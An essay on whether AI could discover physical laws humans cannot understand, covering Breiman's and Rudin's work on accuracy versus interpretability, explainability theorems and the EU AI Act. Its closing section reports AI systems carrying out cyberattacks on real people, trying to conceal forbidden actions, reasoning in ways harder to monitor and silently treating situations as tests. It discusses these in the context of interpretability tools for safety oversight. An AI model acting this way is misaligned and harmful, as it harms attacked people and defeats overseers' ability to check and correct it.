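*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes experts learning from a machine on a small scale. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, helped collect 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading specialist about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to solve nearly 90 per cent of them.

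Raju and his colleagues then gave the model the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Its replies instead identified subtle errors in the human solutions, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of the faulty solutions. He now runs one of his old papers through the model every day, and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

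The physicists could follow these corrections once they had seen them. But the problems were well-defined calculations within existing theories, so they don't show whether a machine could teach physicists a new law. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, similarly told Kagan-Kans that physicists find AI helpful with calculations that "in the past were maybe too long". This help eases one of the three complaints people make about difficult theories, that their consequences are too hard to compute.

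Kagan-Kans doubts that physics will change in the same way as mathematics, because physicists have to test their ideas by experiment and the field's biggest questions are so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help. He suggests that, at least for a while, AI may even let physicists spend less time on calculation and more on concepts.

### Why a law could be harder to learn than a theorem

In most of these cases, a result that looked opaque at first became simpler within days or months. This counts against Schwartz's expectation that machines won't be able to explain things to people. Machines also did much of the explaining. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof and write Rubinstein's guide.

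But people selected these cases by choosing the problems and putting the most effort into understanding the famous results. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, and Buzzard noted in mid-November that many had not yet been through all the Lean checks, let alone a search for simpler proofs.

Besides being famous, the selected problems have statements that people can understand. People understood what the Riemann hypothesis said long before anyone could prove it, though they can't yet follow why it is true. Premise 3 concerns a law that people can't follow at all. The mathematical counterpart would be a theorem whose *statement* nobody could understand. Lean could certify such a theorem as easily as any other, but no one would have a reason to look for a shorter proof. If machines have already proved some theorems like this, mathematicians may not have noticed.

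Physicists would also have less reason to accept an opaque law than mathematicians have to accept an opaque proof. De Toffoli and Duede note that a proof can transmit certainty in a way that empirical evidence can't. Lean checks a proof against fixed axioms, but a law of physics that has agreed with every measurement so far may fail the next one.

This affects how quickly people can simplify what a machine has found. After Sernau's team cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines, Rubinstein's computers took five hours to confirm that the short version proved exactly the same theorems. A physicist who found a simpler version of a machine's law could not check it this way. Wherever the two versions gave different predictions, someone would have to run an experiment, and for a gravitational-wave detector that could mean building kilometres of new tunnel.

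## Whether accuracy must cost interpretability

If every simplified version of a machine's law predicted less well than the original, scientists who insisted on theories they could understand would lose accuracy, as premise 4 claims. Statisticians were already arguing about this trade-off in 2001, mostly over medical, financial and legal data. Two recent papers have tried to settle parts of the question with proofs.

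### Forests and scorecards

A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and anyone can follow it. A random forest grows 50 or 100 different trees from the same data and lets them vote. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, compared the two on ten sets of data, including these four:

| Task | Errors, forest | Errors, single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
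| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because the votes of 100 trees are hard to untangle. He concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors", and called this the Occam dilemma. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

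Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, replied with a counterexample. His scorecard rated applicants by adding up points for their characteristics. It slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built for the same data. Breiman answered that the scorecard was an exception. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) retells the exchange and concludes that Hoadley's result is the norm.

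Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had already called the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

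Rudin also thinks Breiman's table understates how accurate trees can be. Breiman's 1984 program chose questions by rules of thumb and never searched for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees within minutes.

An interpretable model can even lead to better predictions. When Rudin's team tried to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms they tested differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But power engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data, and fixing these problems improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

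### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin explains these results with another of Breiman's observations rather than by claiming that nature is simple. Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. If a statistician wants a formula that uses five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many of the resulting formulas will usually predict almost equally well.

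Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some family that satisfy

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ

Here L is a model's average error on the training data, and θ is the extra error people will accept. If the set contains a model people can understand, choosing it adds at most θ to the average error.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) uses a geometric argument to show that larger Rashomon sets contain more simple models. The argument treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simpler one within some small distance. If the Rashomon set has room for four separate balls of that radius, each ball contains a simpler model, so the set contains at least four.

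Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the inputs don't determine. For example, suppose the true relation between two quantities is

y = 2x + 0.1x²

where x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Leaving out the second term adds 0.002 to the mean squared error. If noise already contributes an error of 1, the straight line's error is 1.002, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. If noise contributes only 0.0001, the straight line's error is 21 times as large as the true formula's.

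Noise also makes complicated models do worse on new data, because they fit chance patterns in their training data. Analysts then have to use simpler models anyway.

### Where the argument fails

The argument holds only if there is enough noise to make many models nearly equal in accuracy, and if some simple models are nearly as accurate as the complicated ones. The second condition can fail even when the true rule is short. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when its two switches are in different positions. A scorecard that assigns points to each switch's position and predicts that the lamp is on above some total can get at most three of the four combinations right. A decision tree that checks both switches gets all four right, so whether a simple model exists depends on which models count as simple.

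Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't apply when there is very little noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, and enormous neural networks dominate image recognition and language. Breiman's table fits this distinction fairly well. The forest hardly improved predictions of diabetes, which were wrong about a quarter of the time even at best, but it cut errors in recognizing letters by nearly three-quarters.

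For images, Rudin has more hope for networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were adapted from. But the comparison comes at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network, so people can follow only the last part of the calculation.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests trying several very different algorithms as a quick check before searching for a simple model. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large. Results for the jet taggers are mixed. On W-boson jets, the image network and the standard observables performed almost equally well. On top-quark jets, the ATLAS taggers differed widely, so although that task also has some noise, there is evidently not enough to make the taggers perform equally well.

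Planetary motion has almost no noise, so the Rashomon argument gives no reason to expect a simple model of it. Yet Newton's law of gravitation is short and extremely accurate. Where the argument doesn't apply, the best model may still be simple for another reason, such as the sparseness of physical laws that Roberts described.

A large Rashomon set can also be a problem for physicists. Breiman used the effect to warn that a model can fit the data well and still misrepresent how nature produces them. For example, roughly 40 formulas scored better than the Friedmann equation on measurements of the universe's expansion. A physicist who picked the simplest of them would have lost no accuracy on those measurements but might have had the wrong law.

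### Explanations shorter than the model

If no simple model predicts as well as a complicated one, scientists might keep the complicated model and ask for a simpler explanation of it. Rudin objects that such explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this objection into a theorem. Let f be the model, g the explanation, and K the description length of each. If

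K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then there is at least one input for which f and g give different outputs.

Suppose f and g always gave the same output. Then the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f's description length could be no greater than g's. This contradicts the assumption that g's description length is smaller.

The theorem is about the shortest program that behaves like the model, which may be much shorter than the model's file. A network with 160,000 bits of parameters might compute exactly what a 2,000-bit program could. In that case, a short and perfectly faithful explanation of the network would exist.

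Trained networks are rarely so simple to explain, because a faithful explanation has to reproduce their mistakes too. Physicists usually don't want the mistakes, though. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their network didn't quite match the network's behavior, but it was a better theory of the solar system.

The error that Rao's theorem guarantees may also be very small. The explanation may differ from the model for only one input, and if the outputs have ten decimal places, the difference may be only in the last place.

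Rao is wrong to claim that the average error must also be above zero even when some inputs never occur. Suppose a model accepts 1,048,576 inputs but only half of them ever occur. It always answers 0 on the inputs that occur, and it answers 0 or 1 in a random pattern on the other 524,288. Describing the whole model takes about 524,288 bits. The explanation "the answer is always 0" takes almost none, and its average error is exactly zero.

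Rao's proof doesn't account for this because it assumes that little information is needed to correct the explanation on the unused inputs. In this example, the corrections make up nearly all of the model's description. A short explanation of a jet tagger could similarly leave out how the tagger would respond to jets that no collision can produce.

Scientists have to be careful about which inputs they dismiss, because some that have never occurred may occur later. For example, a planet's orbit may always have been an ellipse until a second star passes by.

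Some models force every short explanation to make many errors. Rao considers a function that gives a random yes-or-no answer to each of 2ⁿ inputs. Rao's calculation shows that any explanation up to about 18 per cent of the length of the full table of answers must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With about a million inputs, that limit is roughly 189,000 bits. Rao argues that the same holds for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but this is too strong. An explanation could list 60 per cent of the answers and guess the rest, and it would be wrong only about 20 per cent of the time.

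But a machine could not learn such a function either. After training on 60 per cent of the answers, its predictions for the rest would still be no better than guesses, so people would lose no accuracy on new cases by refusing to use the machine.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose outputs change only gradually as the inputs change. Such a function can be described by dividing the space of inputs into cells and listing one value for each. With ten divisions in each direction, two inputs need 100 cells, six need a million and ten need ten billion. A table might have to be that long, but a formula can be much shorter. Rao then claims a lower limit on the error of short explanations for every smooth function. That can't be right, because a function that always gives the same output is smooth and has a short, perfect explanation.

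### Explanation length plus prediction error

Rao's theorem compares a model with its explanation but doesn't cover how well the model predicts. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, include the quality of the predictions, which they measure by log perplexity. This is −log₂ Q, where Q is the probability the model gave the actual outcome. A model that gave the outcome a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits, and one that gave it a probability of 1 scores 0.

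They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability the model gives to each output. For an explanation of ℓ bits, they prove that

average log perplexity + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ average C(y|x) + c

C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the outcome y from the input x. The constant c is the same for every model.

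The proof uses the idea behind the two-part score for theories. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the outcome y to someone who already has the input x. The sender first transmits the explanation, from which the receiver can calculate the model's probabilities. Both can then use a code with shorter codewords for likelier outcomes, so the actual outcome takes about −log₂ Q bits. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends. The whole message is a program for producing y from x, so it can't be shorter than the shortest such program, apart from a constant.

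Suppose the outcomes have an average complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the explanation is 100,000 bits long. The logarithmic term is only about 33 bits. If one ignores the constant, the average log perplexity must be at least about 900,000 bits.

If each outcome is a string of a million binary digits, that is an error of 0.9 bits per digit, compared with 1 bit per digit for guessing by coin toss. The model would have given each correct digit a typical probability of only about 54 per cent. To predict almost perfectly, it would need an explanation nearly a million bits long.

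The inequality also applies to theories that people write themselves, because the text of a precise theory is a completely faithful explanation of it. The inequality is therefore more relevant to premise 4 than Rao's theorem is. When outcomes are complex enough, every short theory must predict them badly.

### Long enough to be hopeless, short enough to read

Both papers use shortness as a proxy for interpretability. This is reasonable in a proof of impossibility, since nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone who read English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A language model with a billion parameters, small by today's standards, takes up 16 billion bits, so reading it at that rate would take four years. The record for memorising digits of π is 70,000, or only about 233,000 bits.

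Suzuki and Wang argue that any long explanation that is easy because it is repetitive also has a short equivalent. For example, the digits 01 written a million times can be replaced by an instruction to write 01 a million times. So if no short explanation exists, a long one can't be easy by being repetitive.

Shortness doesn't make an explanation understandable, though. The smaller of the two top-quark taggers in the 2019 comparison had 34,000 parameters, or about 1.1 million bits at 32 bits each. At Suzuki and Wang's reading speed, a person could read them all in under two and a half hours without understanding the tagger any better. So although the theorems can show that some explanations are beyond human understanding, they can't establish that any explanation is understandable.

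The theorems are also hard to apply to real cases. A physicist can show that the outcomes have low complexity by finding a short program that generates them, but has no general way to show that their complexity is high.

### Laws, chance and patternless facts

How much the inequality limits theories in physics depends on what makes the outcomes complex. Three sets of a million yes-or-no outcomes illustrate this.

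In the first set, the outcomes are the colours of a million cells produced by Rule 110, and the input is the starting row. In the second, they record which of a million radioactive atoms decay during one half-life, so each atom has an even chance of decaying. In the third, they record which of a million patches of sky contain a bright star, and half do, in no pattern. The table compares the best theory of up to 1,000 bits with the best model of any length, ignoring the constant.

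| Outcomes | Complexity given the inputs | Error of best short theory | Error of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | Under 1,000 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Radioactive decay | About 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| Patternless stars | About 1,000,000 bits | At least about 999,000 bits | 0 |

For Rule 110, a short program produces all the outcomes, so Suzuki and Wang's inequality doesn't exclude a short and perfect theory. The same is true of anything that follows from the known laws of physics when the inputs include the full starting conditions. If Hutter is right that a program for those laws would fit in 20,000 bytes, the complexity of the outcomes can't be much more than 160,000 bits, however many there are. The inequality doesn't account for running time, so it doesn't apply to the complaint that a law's consequences are too hard to compute.

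Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that their result is harmless when a short program generates the true outputs. They suspect that no such program exists for language, because nothing produced good text before very large models. Physics seems different, since short laws have repeatedly made extremely accurate predictions.

The outcomes for the radioactive atoms are complex only because they are random. A one-line theory gives each atom a probability of one half of decaying. Its prediction error is 1 bit per atom, and no model can do better. That error accounts for all the complexity, so scientists lose no accuracy by using the short theory.

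Only in the case of the stars does accuracy require giving up interpretability. A machine can store the whole list and answer every question correctly, while any theory of 1,000 bits does little better than guessing. But such a list is part of the initial conditions, not the laws.

A law could be equally patternless. In Roberts's example, every possible group of particles has its own interaction strength, so the law for twenty particles would contain about a million independent numbers, which no short theory could replace. The inequality shows what people would lose if nature had such laws, but it gives no reason to think that nature has them.

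Even then, the guaranteed loss may be small, because a single prediction in physics is often short. A jet tagger's answer, top or ordinary, is one bit, so the inequality doesn't constrain it unless a great many jets are treated as one large input. Suppose a law that takes 1,000,000 bits to state determines a billion such answers exactly, and no shorter program produces them. A theory of 100,000 bits must then have a total error of at least about 900,000 bits, which is less than a thousandth of a bit per answer. The theory's actual error could be much larger than this minimum.

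Suzuki and Wang also prove that a very short model can approximate an extremely complex law as closely as anyone likes. They start with a simple rule that assigns a probability to each of infinitely many outcomes. They then make one outcome very slightly more likely and another less likely by the same amount. The first outcome takes an enormous number of bits to specify, so an exact statement of the new law must be enormous too, but the old rule predicts almost as well. If nature were like this, premise 3 would be true and premise 4 would be practically false. The exact law would be too long for anyone to read, and the readable one would be wrong by less than any experiment could detect.

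## What follows for demands that learned models be interpretable

People ask for interpretable models for several reasons. Physicists hope to learn something about nature. Engineers want to find a model's mistakes and know when to stop trusting it. Someone refused a loan wants to know why, and a company that builds an AI system needs to check the system's goals. A law of nature that nobody could understand would defeat the physicists' purpose, but it would matter much less to the others.

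### Learning about nature

Schwartz attributed the demand for interpretability to human bias. He noted that scientists are wary of AI even when its predictions pass their tests, unless somebody can explain its success in simple terms. He called the quest to understand machines "short-sighted" and didn't think people should regret giving it up. People already admire athletes and artists who can do things they can't, he argued, and could admire machines in the same way.

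His comparison with astronomy doesn't quite work here. People who accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun gave up a false belief, but a physicist who stopped trying to understand nature would be giving up a goal, which can't be true or false. If the best theory is beyond human understanding, physicists can't reach that goal, but they weren't biased to want it.

Gambhir and colleagues advise physicists to decide task by task how much interpretability they need, and to consider explainability separately. Their advice comes to roughly this:

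| Task | Interpretability needed | Explainability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stand-in for a known theory | Little | A great deal |
| Precise measurement of a known constant | Little | A great deal |
| Analysis that others must be able to repeat | A great deal | Some |
| Claimed discovery | A great deal | A great deal |

A stand-in is a network that imitates a slow program, such as a simulation of how galaxies form, but runs much faster. Physicists can compare it with the original program, so they mainly need to know where it stops being accurate. A claimed discovery has no original to compare it with, so nobody can check it properly without interpreting it. It is also only a list of numbers unless someone can relate it to existing knowledge.

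Physicists usually sort jets with a tagger as a step towards measuring something else. Gambhir and colleagues report that much of a more accurate tagger's advantage disappears by the final measurement. Physicists may therefore lose less by choosing a more readable tagger than they would expect from comparing the taggers alone.

Gambhir and colleagues also argue that every scientific task needs some interpretability and explainability, and that a model nobody can even partly understand has "little-to-no scientific value". People partly understand even AlphaFold, an apparent counterexample, because its designers built in the fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. Gambhir and colleagues conjecture that people can interpret or explain something about any model that has predictive value.

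If they are right, no useful law could be completely incomprehensible. But people might know that a law conserves energy and understand nothing else about it, so this is a weaker obstacle to premise 3 than it sounds. Their standard for discoveries doesn't rule out such a law either, because physicists could refuse to call it a discovery and still use its predictions.

The demand for insight has had mixed results so far. Gambhir and colleagues credit explainable networks with new findings about how clumps of dark matter form. But they say particle physicists have "not yet" learned anything new *from* a network, as opposed to *with* one.

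### Finding errors

Golubeva objected that Schwartz had considered what AI might achieve in physics but ignored how people were already using it. Her main example, from a talk by the researcher Jayashree Kalpathy-Cramer, is a model that classified X-ray images. It worked well on images from the laboratory that supplied its training data but poorly on images from a second laboratory.

Researchers then ran an ablation study, which means removing parts of a model or its input to see what changes. They found that the model relied largely on the markers that laboratories put in the margins of their images. Even with this corrected, the model's performance still varied strongly with the size and resolution of the image, the machine that took it, and the patient's age and ethnicity.

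Golubeva argues that better training data would not eliminate the need to understand a model. Removing every misleading clue is very hard, she says, and even after researchers have done their best, people would still have to decide when to rely on the model. Without understanding it, they can either use it only where they already know the answers, which is of little use in science, or take a risk that she considers unacceptable.

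Physicists sometimes have a third option, which is to wait and see whether a model's prediction, such as an eclipse, comes true. A patient who needs a diagnosis today can't wait for the outcome.

The example supports a slightly weaker claim than Golubeva's. An ordinary test on new images showed that the model was failing, and inspection was needed to find out why. But if every available image had come from the first laboratory, inspection might have been the only way to notice the problem.

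This case doesn't depend on whether nature is comprehensible. Anyone can understand that a model shouldn't diagnose patients from a label in the margin of an X-ray, even if the correct rule for reading the X-ray is too complicated for anyone to follow. People can look for mistakes of this kind without understanding the rest of the model.

One common tool for the search is the Shapley value, which measures how much each input contributes to a model's output. Suppose a jet tagger gives a jet a score of 0.5 with no inputs, 0.7 given only the mass, 0.6 given only the number of prongs, and 0.9 given both. Adding the mass raises the score by 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for the number of prongs, calculated the same way, is 0.15.

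This might reassure a physicist who expected the mass to matter most, but Gambhir and colleagues warn that it shows only that the tagger fits the physicist's expectations, which may be wrong. If the prongs had mattered most, the physicist could have called the result a fault or a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance which results would be grounds for changing the model, much as experimenters fix their methods before looking at their data. If no result would lead to a change, there may be no reason to interpret the model.

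### Knowing where a model stops being valid

A physicist can see from Newton's formula that it will fail at very short distances, but nobody can tell a network's limits from its parameters. Gambhir and colleagues point out that a network that works outside its training data may do so by luck. People who can't understand a model have to rely on other checks.

The most common check is a held-out test, which uses data the model didn't see in training. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. But that estimate applies only to X-rays from the same source. If all 3,000 had come from the first laboratory, they would have had the same markers, and the model could have passed.

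An error bar is an estimate of how far off a prediction is likely to be. One way to get one is to train ten copies of a network from different random starting values and measure how much their predictions differ. If all ten learned to read the markers, their predictions would agree closely, and the error bar would be small even though the answer was wrong. Physicists have a similar problem even with measurements they understand well, such as those that gave two conflicting values of the fine-structure constant.

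Physicists can also check a model in limiting cases, where they already know the answer. Consider again the formula that an imaginary program found in gravitational data:

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³

Each time the distance r doubles, Newton's term halves and the new term falls to an eighth. Far from the star, the formula therefore agrees with Newton's, as it should. But it would also agree if the new term were α/r⁴ or α/r⁵. Checks in limiting cases are good for exposing bad theories, but they can't confirm a new theory in the conditions where its predictions differ from the old theory's.

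A machine-checked proof can cover every input in a given range, which no test on samples can do. For example, a proof might establish that changing the margin of an X-ray never changes the model's diagnosis, but somebody would first have to suspect that the margin mattered. Nobody could prove that the diagnoses are correct, because nobody can define disease exactly in terms of pixels. In physics, a proof can show what follows from a law, but finding out whether the law is true requires experiments.

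Physicists could still run all four checks on a law that nobody understood. But they would have lost their best guide to which checks to make, and they would have less reason to trust the law in conditions they hadn't tested. This is a gap in premise 4, which assumes that people know which model is more accurate, when they may know that only for conditions like those they have tested.

### Accuracy and patients' lives

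The philosopher Alex John London has made the strongest case for putting accuracy first. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of offsetting benefits to patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium's effect on mood is still unexplained. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows why.

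The comparison with drugs shows that good evidence can sometimes replace understanding. But an aspirin tablet is much the same in every hospital, whereas X-ray images differ from one machine to the next. Evidence that a model works in one hospital may therefore be a weaker guide to whether it will work in another than it would be for a drug.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a model helps patients only if doctors use it well. In an invented example, doctors alone are right in 85 per cent of cases, an opaque model in 95 per cent and an interpretable one in 92 per cent. If doctors follow the opaque model in a random half of cases and the interpretable one in a random 90 per cent, they will be right in 90 per cent of cases with the opaque model and 91.3 per cent with the interpretable one. The result would reverse if doctors learned to trust the opaque model, so the value of interpretability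 in a hospital depends partly on habits that may change.

Hospitals could instead keep the opaque model and add a program that explains its answers, but Hatherley and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Such a program might highlight the part of a breast scan that most influenced the model's diagnosis. A doctor who disagreed with the diagnosis would still have little reason to change their mind, because the highlighting doesn't show whether the diagnosis is a good one.

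### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including those that banks use to judge whether people can repay a loan. Article 13 requires the makers of these systems to design them to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions in which an organisation relies on a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems that run critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

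The EU has postponed much of this. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to an amendment to the Act in June 2026. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses such as lending, including Article 13, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

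It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and it isn't in the chapter that contains the main rules for high-risk systems. But the right it grants concerns only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. The European Parliament reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. So companies have no agreed standard for how transparent a system must be. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment is mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only gained time.

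The consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records count the same debt twice. If the bank tells the applicant that their debts were the main reason, the applicant can find the mistake. A complete description of the bank's network would be much less useful.

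Even if the best predictor of who repays loans were incomprehensible, lawmakers could decide that nobody should be denied a loan for reasons that no one can state. They might learn from Premise 4 how much accuracy they would lose by doing so, but not whether that loss is acceptable.

### Rules that accept incomplete explanations

Rao argues that some rules ask for the impossible. Let κ(δ) be the length of the shortest explanation of a model whose error is at most δ. A company can satisfy a rule that limits explanations to k bits and their error to δ only if

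k ≥ κ(δ)

Rao suspects that Article 13 breaks this condition for complex models, because it requires that users be able to interpret systems that must also stay accurate. More generally, Rao claims that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error in those explanations. Lawmakers would have to limit the models, accept some error, or stop expecting people to understand the explanations. Rao recommends allowing less error where the risks are higher, and setting different requirements for different audiences, such as auditors and customers.

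The recommendations are more convincing than the claim of impossibility. Rao's theorem guarantees only that a much shorter explanation will differ from the model somewhere, and the difference may be negligible. Rao also wants regulators to assess whether a requirement is feasible before they impose it, but there is no general way to calculate κ(δ) or any other description length.

The law also requires less than Rao suggests. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of one decision, so the explanation can leave out nearly everything else about the model. Rao's own results show that explaining a model for a limited range of inputs can take far fewer bits than explaining the whole model.

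Suzuki and Wang similarly conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be less than completely faithful, and that researchers should explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible advice for large language models, but "always" is too strong, because the three rules that predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS fully explain their own predictions. A regulator who assumed every explanation must be incomplete might not ask whether a simple model would do.

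### Checking what an AI system is aiming at

Developers also want to know whether an AI system is trying to do what they intended. One way to check has been to read the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that this check may become less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

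Such checks have become more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and computer systems, and have tried to cover up actions their developers had forbidden.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on trying to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into parts that people could understand and describing how those parts work together. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that turn a network's internal activity into text were improving.

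*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the original model into a description in words, and the second is trained to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the descriptions have to carry information about what was happening inside the model.

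When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. But the tool's training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey says that as written reasoning becomes a worse guide, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

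Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Some researchers remain hopeful about full explanations. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most of the individual neurons in even the largest models. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but at least 99 per cent were after ordinary improvements to the design.

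If Cammarata is right, complete explanations may be closer than Anthropic's change of plan suggests. But we could understand every neuron without understanding the network, just as we can know the rule for each cell of Rule 110 without knowing what pattern it will produce.

A system's aims are facts about a machine that people built, so they could be comprehensible even if the laws of physics were not. Developers also don't need to understand everything a system knows to find out whether it is hiding something. If a machine discovered a law that people couldn't understand, they would depend on the machine to apply it and couldn't spot a false prediction by checking the reasoning. Knowing the machine's aims would then matter even more.
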